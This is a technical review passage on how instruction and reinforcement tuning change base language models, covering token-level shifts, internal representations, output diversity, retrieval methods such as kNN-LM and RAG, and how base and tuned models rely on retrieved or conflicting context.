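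The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and took the next token from a reinforcement-trained model wherever the two models differed enough. The base model alone solved about 8% of the problems. Using SimpleRL's tokens for an average of 38 tokens per solution, or under 4%, raised accuracy to over 25%, SimpleRL's own level. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens per solution, or 8%, raised it to over 44%. In the reverse test, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution brought accuracy back down to 8%, although most of the substituted words looked reasonable.

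Changing very few tokens can therefore triple a model's score. Where the probabilities differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In that sense the better solutions were already available to the base model. But three options at each of 38 points would give over 10¹⁸ paths. Even if many of them lead to the right answer, choosing well at each point is a large part of solving the problem.

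Some training moves a model further from what the base model was likely to write. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested several methods on problems that the starting model usually failed. With one reinforcement learning method, tokens that started with a probability below 0.1% became the first choice more than ten times as often as with the others. The common methods thus tend to choose among continuations that were already likely, but other methods may not.

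### Supervised fine-tuning changes more tokens than reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied Lin and colleagues' test to models they had trained on reasoning problems adapted from programming contests. The shares were:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

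The starting models were already tuned, so these figures measure the effect of an extra round of training rather than the step from base model to assistant. After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which resemble the wording of the training problems. After reinforcement learning, they included "count", "sum" and "determined".

Reinforcement learning changed far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning but improved mathematics scores more. For Qwen3 4B, the average over four mathematics tests rose from 64.2% to 65.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 69.0% with reinforcement learning. In the other two models, reinforcement learning was ahead by only 0.3 and 1.2 points.

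The small shift partly follows from the method. Supervised fine-tuning used contest solutions generated by another language model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts at problems it had solved in one to seven of eight tries. The model could therefore already produce a solution to every problem used in reinforcement learning. How much of a tuned model's behaviour comes from its base model will depend on which of these methods produced most of the change.

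Nearly all of these results fit the claim that a tuned model mostly chooses among continuations that are plausible under its base model. They contradict the stronger claim that tuning changes only style.

### Facts, truth and confidence inside the model

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of the two models, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model stores facts, they gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one about Seattle. They copied the internal activity at one layer and token from the true statement's run into the false one's, then measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE", with a large shift marking a place that carries the fact.

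The resulting maps were almost the same before and after tuning, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between Llama's base and tuned versions across seven sets of statements. Activity copied from the base model into the tuned model nearly always had the expected effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. It seems the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed some that the base model can't use.

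The model's internal distinction between true and false statements also carried over. Subtracting a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones gives a direction that separates the two. Applied to the tuned Llama's activity, the base model's direction classified statements as true or false about as well as the tuned model's own direction did, with differences of less than four percentage points on six datasets.

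Du and colleagues were less successful in explaining why tuned models are overconfident. They examined *entropy neurons*, a plausible cause because these last-layer neurons make a model's next-token probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order, much as temperature does. They could not trace the change in confidence to these neurons, because the base and tuned models had largely the same ones, with similar weights. The neurons might still be more active after tuning, which a comparison of weights would miss.

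### Refusals and new concepts

Base models refuse some harmful requests before any tuning. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 99% for a version with supervised fine-tuning and 98% for the official tuned model. Assistants in ordinary documents often decline such requests, so a base model may well predict a refusal. Recent base models may also have learned refusals from chatbot text on the web. Such text can't explain every refusal, though, because LLaMA 1 7B's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and it still refuses about half of such requests in some tests, often by claiming not to understand. The rates vary a lot with the wording of the prompt.

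The internal direction associated with refusal differed greatly between the base and tuned Llama, unlike the one for truthfulness. So although refusal exists before tuning, tuning seems to do more than make it more frequent.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for concepts that only a tuned model has. They trained a *crosscoder* on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of concepts that together reconstruct the activity of both models. Each concept has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model, and comparing their lengths gives a score:

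s = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Here d_chat and d_base are the two directions. The score is 1 for a concept found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one that matters equally in both. An earlier version of the method labelled too many concepts as chat-only, because it penalised long directions and could shrink a weak base direction to zero. Minder and colleagues replaced that penalty with a limit on how many concepts can be active at once.

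The remaining chat-only concepts were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user, missing information, requests for a specific length and various grounds for refusal. About 40% responded mainly to the chat template's markers.

To test whether these concepts affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activity and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half of the concepts removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half removed 6%. Using the chat model's activity only at the template's markers reduced the difference at least as much as the more chat-specific half did. The two models also differed over three times as much in the opening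 tokens as over the whole reply. These results agree with the token-shift test, in which the tuned model's influence was greatest at the beginning.

But the dictionary missed much of the difference later in the reply, and the experiment covered only one layer of a small model. The experiment also can't show whether tuning created a concept or changed which text an existing one responds to, and the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on that distinction.

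### Can prompting bring back the lost variety?

If so much of the base model remains, its variety might remain too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes this view when it describes verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, as a way around mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude instead that the loss of variety is in the learned weights. *PRISM* (2026) cites them for the point that changing how a program samples may not be enough, and proposes training models to produce different kinds of answer on demand.

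The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Weights determine a model's answers to every prompt, so a loss of diversity can be in the weights and still disappear when the prompt changes. The experiments also tested different things. Karouzos and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning but didn't ask for varied answers. Verbalized sampling restored the diversity of Tülu 3's poems to only about two-thirds of the base model's level.

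Other results support the case for prompting. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that removing the structure of the chat template generally made tuned models' answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for all the correct answers to simple questions that have many. Within 100 answers, an 8B Llama model covered 92.4% of the correct ones when asked for a plain list and 93.8% with a form of verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain list and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. On such questions, tuning seems to remove few correct answers permanently, and asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities.

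But some effects of tuning seem hard to undo. The best evidence comes from *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), which put the base model's weights back into some layers of tuned models. On open-ended questions, the restored models gave more varied answers that were still accurate. They kept this advantage in all three families tested when every model used verbalized sampling, so verbalized sampling alone had not recovered all the variety. Another sign is that tuned models remain worse than base models at predicting ordinary text.

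Researchers could settle the question by starting with a matched pair of base and tuned models that has a checkpoint for every training stage, such as Olmo 3. They would collect a large pool of the base model's answers, have people remove the bad ones, and group the rest by meaning. They would then give the tuned model the same number of attempts under several prompts, including requests for lists, and count how many groups it reached and how often. They would need many separate lists, because the model might give the same five jokes in each one. They would also need to give the base model the same prompts, since asking for a list may make its answers more varied too.

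If the tuned model produced nearly all the groups about as often as the base model, prompting would be enough. If it kept missing groups that returned when some layers were given back their base-model weights, those prompts could not recover what was lost. The result will probably differ by task. Tuned models can already list most of the correct answers to a simple question, but for stories and poems, recovery has so far been partial, and nobody has a complete list to check against.

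## What does retrieval do to what a model writes?

Asking a tuned model for a list can recover some of the variety in its answers, but everything on the list still comes from the model. Retrieval adds text from outside, so it could in principle supply some of what tuning removes. Retrieval systems either mix a distribution computed from stored text into the model's next-token probabilities or put documents in the prompt. Researchers tested the mixing method on small base models, but all the experiments below with documents in the prompt used tuned models. Differences in the results may therefore be due as much to the models as to the method.

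### Mixing stored text into the predictions

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the *nearest-neighbour language model*, or kNN-LM. A program first runs a base model over a collection of text. At every position it stores the token that came next, along with the vector of numbers that represents the preceding context inside the model. Later, when the model has to predict a token, the program finds the k stored contexts whose vectors are closest to the current one (k was 1,024 in their experiments). Closer neighbours count for more:

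P_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and the sum covers only the neighbours whose next token was y. The program then mixes this distribution with the model's own, P_LM:

P(y | x) = λ × P_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × P_LM(y | x)

Suppose the next token is a year and the program finds three neighbours. Two of them, at distances 1 and 2, continue with "1912", and one at distance 3 continues with "1910". The three weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so P_kNN gives "1912" 91% and "1910" 9%. If the base model gives these years 10% and 15%, the mixture with λ = 0.25 gives them 30% and 13.5%. Every token that follows none of the neighbours loses a quarter of its probability.

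Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model with 247 million parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and stored the same text for retrieval. Perplexity on new articles fell from 18.65 to 16.12, with λ = 0.25 working best. Retrieval helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated something in the training text. Stored text could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, which fell to 13.73 with 3 billion tokens of stored text, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. Storing text from a new field helped less than training on it. A Wikipedia model's perplexity on books fell from 34.84 to 20.47 when it could retrieve from other books, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

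Oddly, a model can gain from looking up text it has already trained on. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of the improvement without any retrieval, so more than half of the gain may have little to do with the stored text.

### Better predictions without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better writing. They used GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter base model further trained on Wikipedia, and TRIME, a model trained to use retrieval. Neither had instruction or preference tuning. Each model read the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote the next 150, with and without the stored text.

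Retrieval lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but its writing did not clearly improve. A score for how closely the generated texts resembled real ones as a group rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.793. The continuations written with retrieval were less predictable to GPT-3, a larger model, whose perplexity rose from 13.1 to 14.8, and the names in them matched those in the real passages no better. TRIME's writing was slightly worse with retrieval on all these measures. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of GPT-2 continuations and preferred the ones without retrieval 51% of the time. These 135 judgments were too few to rule out a modest preference either way.

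Wang and colleagues explain the mismatch by looking at single tokens. Retrieval raised the probability of the real next token at only 42% of positions and lowered it at the rest. Perplexity still fell because the mixing formula limits the losses but allows large gains. With λ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability, which lowers its log-probability by 0.29. If retrieval raises a rare name's probability from 0.1% to 23%, its log-probability rises by 5.4, enough to offset about 19 such losses. But when the model writes, a name with 23% probability is still not chosen about three times out of four, while the small losses affect most of the other words.

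Wang and colleagues also found that the retrieved distribution spread out faster than the base model's own as the text grew longer. By then the program was looking up contexts that the model had written, and a plausible explanation is that these resembled the stored text less and less. The greater spread shows that the neighbours disagreed more, but not that they made the writing worse. The settings were also chosen for low perplexity, so a different λ might suit writing better.

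### Putting documents in the prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave retrieval-augmented generation its name and a formula:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ_d P(d | x) × P_θ(y | x, d)

The sum covers the top few documents, and P(d | x) is the weight that the search program gives to document d. Suppose two documents have weights of 70% and 30%, and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 90% after reading the first and 10% after reading the second. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A second version takes the average afresh at every token, so that one answer can draw on several documents:

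P(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_d P(d | x) × P_θ(yᵢ | x, d, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Like kNN-LM, this version averages next-token distributions.

Many later systems put all the documents into one prompt instead of averaging, so the model computes P_θ(y | x, d₁, …, d_k). This can reduce the variety of answers. A document with a weight of 30% shapes 30% of the answers under the first formula, but it has no guaranteed share in a shared prompt, where a tuned model may always give the answer most of the documents support.

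### More claims across many prompts

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025; figures from the 2026 revision), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured whether retrieval widens the range of claims models make. They tested 27 tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families on 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Each model responded to 200 prompts about each topic, such as a request for an essay, both with and without passages from the top 20 Google results. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

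The measure, *Hill–Shannon diversity*, is the exponential of the Shannon index of the groups' shares. It gives an effective number of different claims. Three equally common claims score 3, while three claims with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 2.8.

A larger sample turns up more rare claims, which would make some models look more varied than others for no good reason. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of a model's full range each sample covers:

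coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with a single claim and f₂ the number with two. If a sample of 1,000 claims has 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, its coverage is about 80%. For each topic, they cut the models' samples down to the lowest coverage that any of them reached.

Without retrieval, the models' average diversity score was about 940. Retrieval raised it by 657 (95% confidence interval 623 to 690), equivalent to about 70% more distinct claims. But the top 40 web pages still contained a wider range of claims, scoring about 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, when asked in 200 different ways.

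Retrieval added the most variety on topics where the search results were varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. American topics were among those with the largest gains, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. The measure does not depend on whether claims are true, so some of the added variety could be errors from web pages.

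### Less variety from the same documents

A different experiment points the other way. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, gave four tuned models 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections, one of everyday requests to chatbots and one on political and social issues. Each model answered every question ten times. The average distance in meaning between the ten answers, measured with embeddings, was:

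| Model | Everyday, no retrieval | Everyday, retrieval | Issues, no retrieval | Issues, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.191 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.172 | 0.087 |

In Hu, Tandon and Arora's study, retrieval reduced diversity by between 36% and 49% in the two open-weight models but barely changed it in the GPT-5 models. Their conclusion that retrieval reduces diversity therefore fits the open-weight models better. On a second measure, the share of claims that differed from one another fell with retrieval in six of the eight comparisons and rose slightly in the other two, both with Qwen3.

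Retrieving more varied documents hardly helped. When a program chose passages that were relevant but different from each other, GPT-OSS's score on political and social issues went from 0.118 to 0.115. Shuffling the passages raised it to 0.152, still below the 0.191 it scored without retrieval.

These findings seem to contradict Wright and colleagues', but the two experiments varied different things. The entropy of a model's answers has two parts:

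H(Y) = H(Y | D) + I(Y; D)

H(Y | D) is the average entropy of the answers when the documents D stay the same, and the mutual information I(Y; D) is the part of their entropy that comes from changes in the documents. If ten answers all draw on the same documents, I(Y; D) is zero, and the documents may reduce H(Y | D) by giving the model something definite to say. Wright and colleagues used 200 prompts per topic, matched passages to each prompt and shuffled the more relevant ones, so I(Y; D) could be large. This would explain why both shuffling and varied search results helped, but it remains a conjecture because the studies also used different models and measures.

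*DIVERGE* addresses this by changing the request as well as the documents. After each answer, the model names a viewpoint that the earlier answers left out, searches for material on it and writes the next answer from that viewpoint. The distances rose to between 0.219 and 0.364. Another language model rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and the average was never more than 0.24 below that of ordinary answers without retrieval. Combining retrieval with verbalized sampling made GPT-5-mini's answers even more varied, but their quality rating on the everyday questions fell to 3.3, compared with 4.3 for the viewpoint method.

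Removing the search step lowered quality. This suggests that much of the variety comes from asking for a new viewpoint and that the documents mainly provide evidence for it. The method costs about 17.5 cents for ten answers, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary retrieval.

### Copies, paraphrases and independent sources

Search results often repeat one another. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested what repetition does to the correctness of short answers, rather than to their variety. They used four tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the models could not answer from parametric knowledge. Every document contained enough information to answer the question. The share of correct answers was:

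| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference to accuracy, but five documents from different genres (news, blogs, social media, corporate texts and encyclopedia entries) raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points. The 8B model still gained 23 points on 252 questions where no document contained the answer's exact or near-exact wording.

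Much of the gain may come from a better chance of including one clear document, although Ross and colleagues attribute it to diversity itself. With a single document, the models averaged 80% when it was an encyclopedia entry and 53% when it was a social media post. A set with all five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry, and a single entry was nearly enough. The 8B model scored 84.6% with one entry, on a smaller set of 551 questions, and the 12B model did slightly better with one entry than with all five genres.

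The documents in this experiment did not contradict each other. Ross and colleagues cite other work in which repeating one side of a dispute swayed models, so copies may have more effect on contested questions.

### When the documents are the model's own

People increasingly publish text written by language models, and search programs can then retrieve it. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop with tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages. The same model then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which joined or replaced the web pages for the next round.

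Most of the 1,019 questions asked for comparisons, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. The researchers counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same people or things. The rest asked for advice or explanation, and counted as collapsed when another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. For GPT-5.2 Chat, the shares of collapsed questions were:

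| What happened in each round | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | Advice, start | Advice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles replaced every page | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| One article replaced one page | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| One article joined a searchable pool | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Across all models and designs, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Collapse did not happen when the researchers added no articles, so repeated sampling alone did not cause it.

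Replacing one page with one article raised the share of collapsed comparisons from 3% to 23% in the next round, not far below the 29% when new articles replaced every page. Part of the reason is that an article either names a streamer or doesn't, and later answers that rely on the article repeat that choice. GPT-5.2 initially named the streamer xQc in half its answers. In the reported run, xQc ended up in every answer, while Ninja, who had often appeared at first, dropped out. Nine runs of the same question ended with different sets of streamers, so the final list depended partly on chance in sampling.

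The models were also much more likely to cite their own articles than other pages. In the second round of the comparison questions, the citation rate was 38.9% for their own articles, compared with 9.4% for other pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. GPT-5.2 rated the models' own articles higher on several qualities, such as how directly they answered the question. But even among documents with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for the models' own articles and 13.3% for the original pages.

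Druck and Smith take this as a sign that models favour their own writing, but the articles may instead have been influential because they were tailor-made summaries. Each one expanded an answer that the model had written to this exact question using the other pages in the set. An article that a different model produced in the same way might have been just as influential. Druck and Smith leave that test to future work, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

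The simulations also leave out new human writing, which would compete with the articles in practice. The detector classed about 39% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as AI-generated, and about 43% in June. Nobody knows how many of those AI-generated pages came from the model that cited them. The study therefore shows that the loop can narrow answers sharply, but not that it is already doing so on the web.

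### Can examples of someone's writing change a model's style?

Retrieval can also supply a person's past writing, in the hope that the model will adopt that person's style. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared this with changing the model's weights. For each of 50 writers of short fiction, Deng trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen3-4B Instruct, a tuned model, on the writer's earlier texts. The retrieval version left the weights unchanged and put the five most relevant passages from those texts in the prompt.

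Deng then measured how well each version predicted other writing by the same author. The extra weights raised the average log-probability per token by 0.473, compared with 0.060 for retrieval, so a typical token became about 60% more probable with the extra weights and 6% more probable with retrieval. The extra weights did better for all 50 authors and on 240 of 250 texts.

Some of this gap may have little to do with personal style. Training on an author's stories also teaches a model to predict stories in general. Testing an adapter trained on a different author would show how much that contributes. The search program chose passages by subject rather than by style. The retrieval prompt also included an instruction to say "no, we have not discussed that" when the passages were irrelevant, which was meant for factual questions and does not suit a story.

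Judgments of the generated text were less decisive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the version with extra weights in 59.8% of 750 comparisons, but Amazon's Nova Premier chose it only 45.9% of the time. One person compared 30 pairs and preferred it in 79.3% of them, but that sample is too small to show which version is better.

The advantage also disappeared with another tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the difference between the two methods fell from 0.413 to 0.003. The large gap between changing the weights and retrieving examples is therefore a finding about one small Qwen model. Deng suggests that heavier preference tuning makes a model's style harder to shift by further training, but the two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison cannot test that idea.

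## Do base and tuned models use retrieved text differently?

The experiments so far that put documents in the prompt used only tuned models, so they cannot show how tuning changes the way a model uses a document. A base model might be better or worse than a tuned one at finding an answer in the text. It might also rely on the text more or less often when the text conflicts with its parametric knowledge. These differences are separate, but a single accuracy score combines them.

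### Higher scores for base models

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested four base models and their tuned versions, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions and passages. They used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search queries, and 11,313 quiz questions from TriviaQA. For each question, a search program fetched one to ten 100-word Wikipedia passages. The researchers prompted each model to extract the answer from one of the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. They counted a response as correct if it included an accepted answer.

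The tuned models received the same plain prompt as the base models and, except for Falcon, a second version with their chat template. With ten documents, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | NQ, base | NQ, tuned | NQ, tuned with template | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | TriviaQA, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5 | 21.1 | 1.5 | 63.9 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
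| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 28.3 | 19.4 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9 | 34.8 | 26.8 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | – | 48.2 | 39.3 | – |

Cuconasu and colleagues report that base models did 20% better than tuned models on average, in relative terms. Mistral was the exception. Averaged over all numbers of documents, its tuned version scored 2.5 points higher than its base version on NQ with the plain prompt, though it scored lower on TriviaQA.

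### Wordy answers and short limits

Cuconasu and colleagues cut answers off at 15 tokens on NQ and 50 on TriviaQA. A tuned model that starts with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" has used most of the 15 tokens before it names anything. They attribute the low scores with chat templates to wordiness. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) argues more generally that a scorer cannot measure the effect of changing the prompt if it treats some answer formats more harshly than others.

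Some of the errors were real, though. One question asked who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The first document, about the film *Batman Returns*, said that the writer had created the film's Penguin for Danny DeVito and mentioned in brackets that Burgess Meredith had played the character on television. The base version of Llama 2 answered "Burgess Meredith". The tuned version, with its template, answered that it was Danny DeVito, an error that a longer limit would not have corrected.

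With a second prompt, the models had to give a supporting quotation and could use up to 200 tokens. With ten documents and no template, the base models still led in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 12 points. But this prompt included a worked example, which probably helps a base model more than a tuned one. The tuned models still did badly with a template. Llama 3 answered 0.7% of NQ questions correctly with a template and ten documents, compared with 27.8% with a template and no documents. Wordiness alone doesn't cause such a large drop, so something else about the templated prompt must have gone wrong.

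### Declining to answer

The other problem is the instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the document does not contain the answer. With one document per question, the document contained an accepted answer for only 39% of TriviaQA questions, so a model that followed the instruction could not score much above 39%. The base version of Llama 2 scored 56%, so at least 17 points must have come from using parametric knowledge on questions where it should have replied "NO-RES".

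Base models seldom declined to answer. The tuned Llama 2 declined 30% of the time when its single document lacked the answer, which is poor compliance but much better than its base model's. All versions of Llama 2 declined less often as the number of documents grew. The tuned Llama 3 declined 45% of unanswerable NQ questions with five documents and 13% with eight.

The tuned models also declined to answer when they shouldn't have. The tuned Mistral replied "NO-RES" when asked for Microsoft's alternative to its User State Migration Tool for small jobs, although one of the documents named Windows Easy Transfer.

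When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction to decline, the gap between base and tuned Llama 2 with ten documents fell from 15 points to 7 on TriviaQA and from 10 to 4 on NQ. They describe the tuned models' improvement as slight and conclude that tuning harms a model's ability to use retrieved documents. In the other three pairs, the gap on TriviaQA changed by less than two points, and the base models stayed 5 to 7 points ahead. On NQ, the base model scored higher in two of the four pairs and the tuned model in the other two.

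The scores without any documents suggest a different reading. The tuned Llama 2 was already 9 points behind its base model on NQ and 18 points behind on TriviaQA, almost exactly its average deficit with documents. The tuned Mistral rose from 18.8% without documents to 34.8% with ten on NQ, while its base model went from 28.1% to 28.9%. Across the four pairs and two datasets, the tuned model gained more than the base model from ten documents in six of eight comparisons. (The prompt without documents was worded differently, so these gains are approximate.)

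The base models' lead therefore seems to come mostly from recalling answers, or from being readier to state them. There is little sign that they read documents better. An earlier study by Cuconasu and others is consistent with this. Its prompts always included a document with the answer, and tuned models did slightly better.

For a quiz, an answer from memory is as good as one from a document. But a company that wants answers only from its own files would prefer the model that declines to answer, even if it scores lower. The pairs tested here are small models from 2023 and 2024, and their tuning was cruder than that of current assistants.

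### When the prompt contradicts the model

A clearer way to measure reliance on a document is to make it false. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated*, did this with three matched pairs of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used 764 facts for two of the pairs and 870 for the third, mostly about which sport an athlete plays. In the short version, the prompt was a false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence:

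"Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of"

The *contextual reliance rate* is the share of such prompts that the model completes with the false answer:

CRR = prompts completed with the answer in the context / all conflict prompts

A longer version expanded the falsehood into a passage with invented evidence, such as Messi's supposed selection by an NBA team. Neither version used a chat template, so both models in a pair received identical text. The rates were:

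| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to repeat a short false statement, but it made little difference when the statement came with a passage. When the tuned models did not repeat the false statement, they usually gave the true answer, though sometimes they gave neither. Gemma gave neither on 48 prompts after tuning and on none before.

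Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards unsupported claims. The short prompt also measures a model's tendency to repeat text. When a text repeats the beginning of a sentence it has just used, it very often repeats the ending too, so "basketball" is a sensible prediction whatever information the model has about Messi. A base model's 67.5% may therefore reflect repetition more than trust. Chan and colleagues raised the same difficulty about base models' reasoning errors.

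The passages differ from the short prompts in their evidence, but they also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question and the word "Answer:". Any of these differences could explain why the tuned models gave the false answer.

### The same attention heads

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that settle the conflict. They studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is making its prediction. For each prompt they took the difference between two scores, from which the model calculates its probabilities:

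L = score of the context answer − score of the remembered answer

They then estimated how much a small change in each head's output would change L, and ranked the heads by that effect. To compare two top-ten lists, they divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the lists share eight heads, there are twelve distinct heads in total and J is 0.67. If they share nine, J is 9/11, or 0.82. On the short prompts, J for base and tuned models was always between these two values. Random lists would share almost no heads. Only two or three heads per pair of models switched between favouring the context and favouring memory.

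To check that these heads cause the behaviour, the researchers replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average. In the base models, the contextual reliance rate fell by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. Doing the same to five random heads in the same half of the network changed the rate by an average of at most 3 points. The rate fell less in the tuned models, by 10 to 34 points, partly because it was lower to begin with.

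Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the existing mechanism, turning some heads up or down, rather than building a new one. The evidence is good for the heads but weaker for the connections between them. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap between base and tuned models was 0.61 for Llama but only 0.39 for Qwen, and it changed with the number of connections compared. The researchers also suggest that tools for steering a base model's heads should work on its tuned version. That would fit the other evidence that much of a base model survives tuning, but they did not test it by transferring a tool.

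### Finding a sentence in a long prompt

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, studied a task with no conflict, the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. The score was the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer.

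In a test of eight matched pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, most tuned models made more errors than their base models when they used the chat template. Without the template, the errors mostly disappeared, and some tuned models did better than their base models. For example, the tuned Llama 2 13B recalled 92.1% of the keywords with its template and 95.8% without it. The model could still find the sentence, but the template made it less likely to do so.

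Wang and colleagues suspected that the template directs attention away from the user's text. They measured how one attention head in a middle layer divided its attention, and in every model the template shifted some of it from the user's tokens to the assistant's. Forcing attention back to the user's text raised Llama 2 13B's recall to 93.8%, which recovered less than half the loss. It also slightly lowered scores on DROP, a test that requires counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. The shift in attention therefore explains at most part of the loss.

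This result and Pandere and colleagues' concern different steps. A model first has to find the relevant text and then either rely on it or disregard it. The template seems to interfere with finding the text, while reliance on the text changed even without a template.

### What the training examples teach

If a document in a training example only repeats information the model has already learned, the model can answer without using the document. Wang and colleagues measured a tuned model's attention to the user's text to estimate how many instructions in three popular fine-tuning datasets depended on that text. Their estimates were 10%, 18% and 23%. They then added a marker to those instructions during training, and used the same marker whenever they wanted the model to rely more on the prompt.

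With Llama 2 7B and the dataset that had the fewest such examples, the marker raised recall on the needle test from 34% to 70%, but the average rating for general questions fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With the dataset that had the most, recall rose from 74% to 93% and the rating rose from 5.8 to 6.2. The marker may have taught the first model the style of a small, unusual group of examples as well as to use the text in its prompt.

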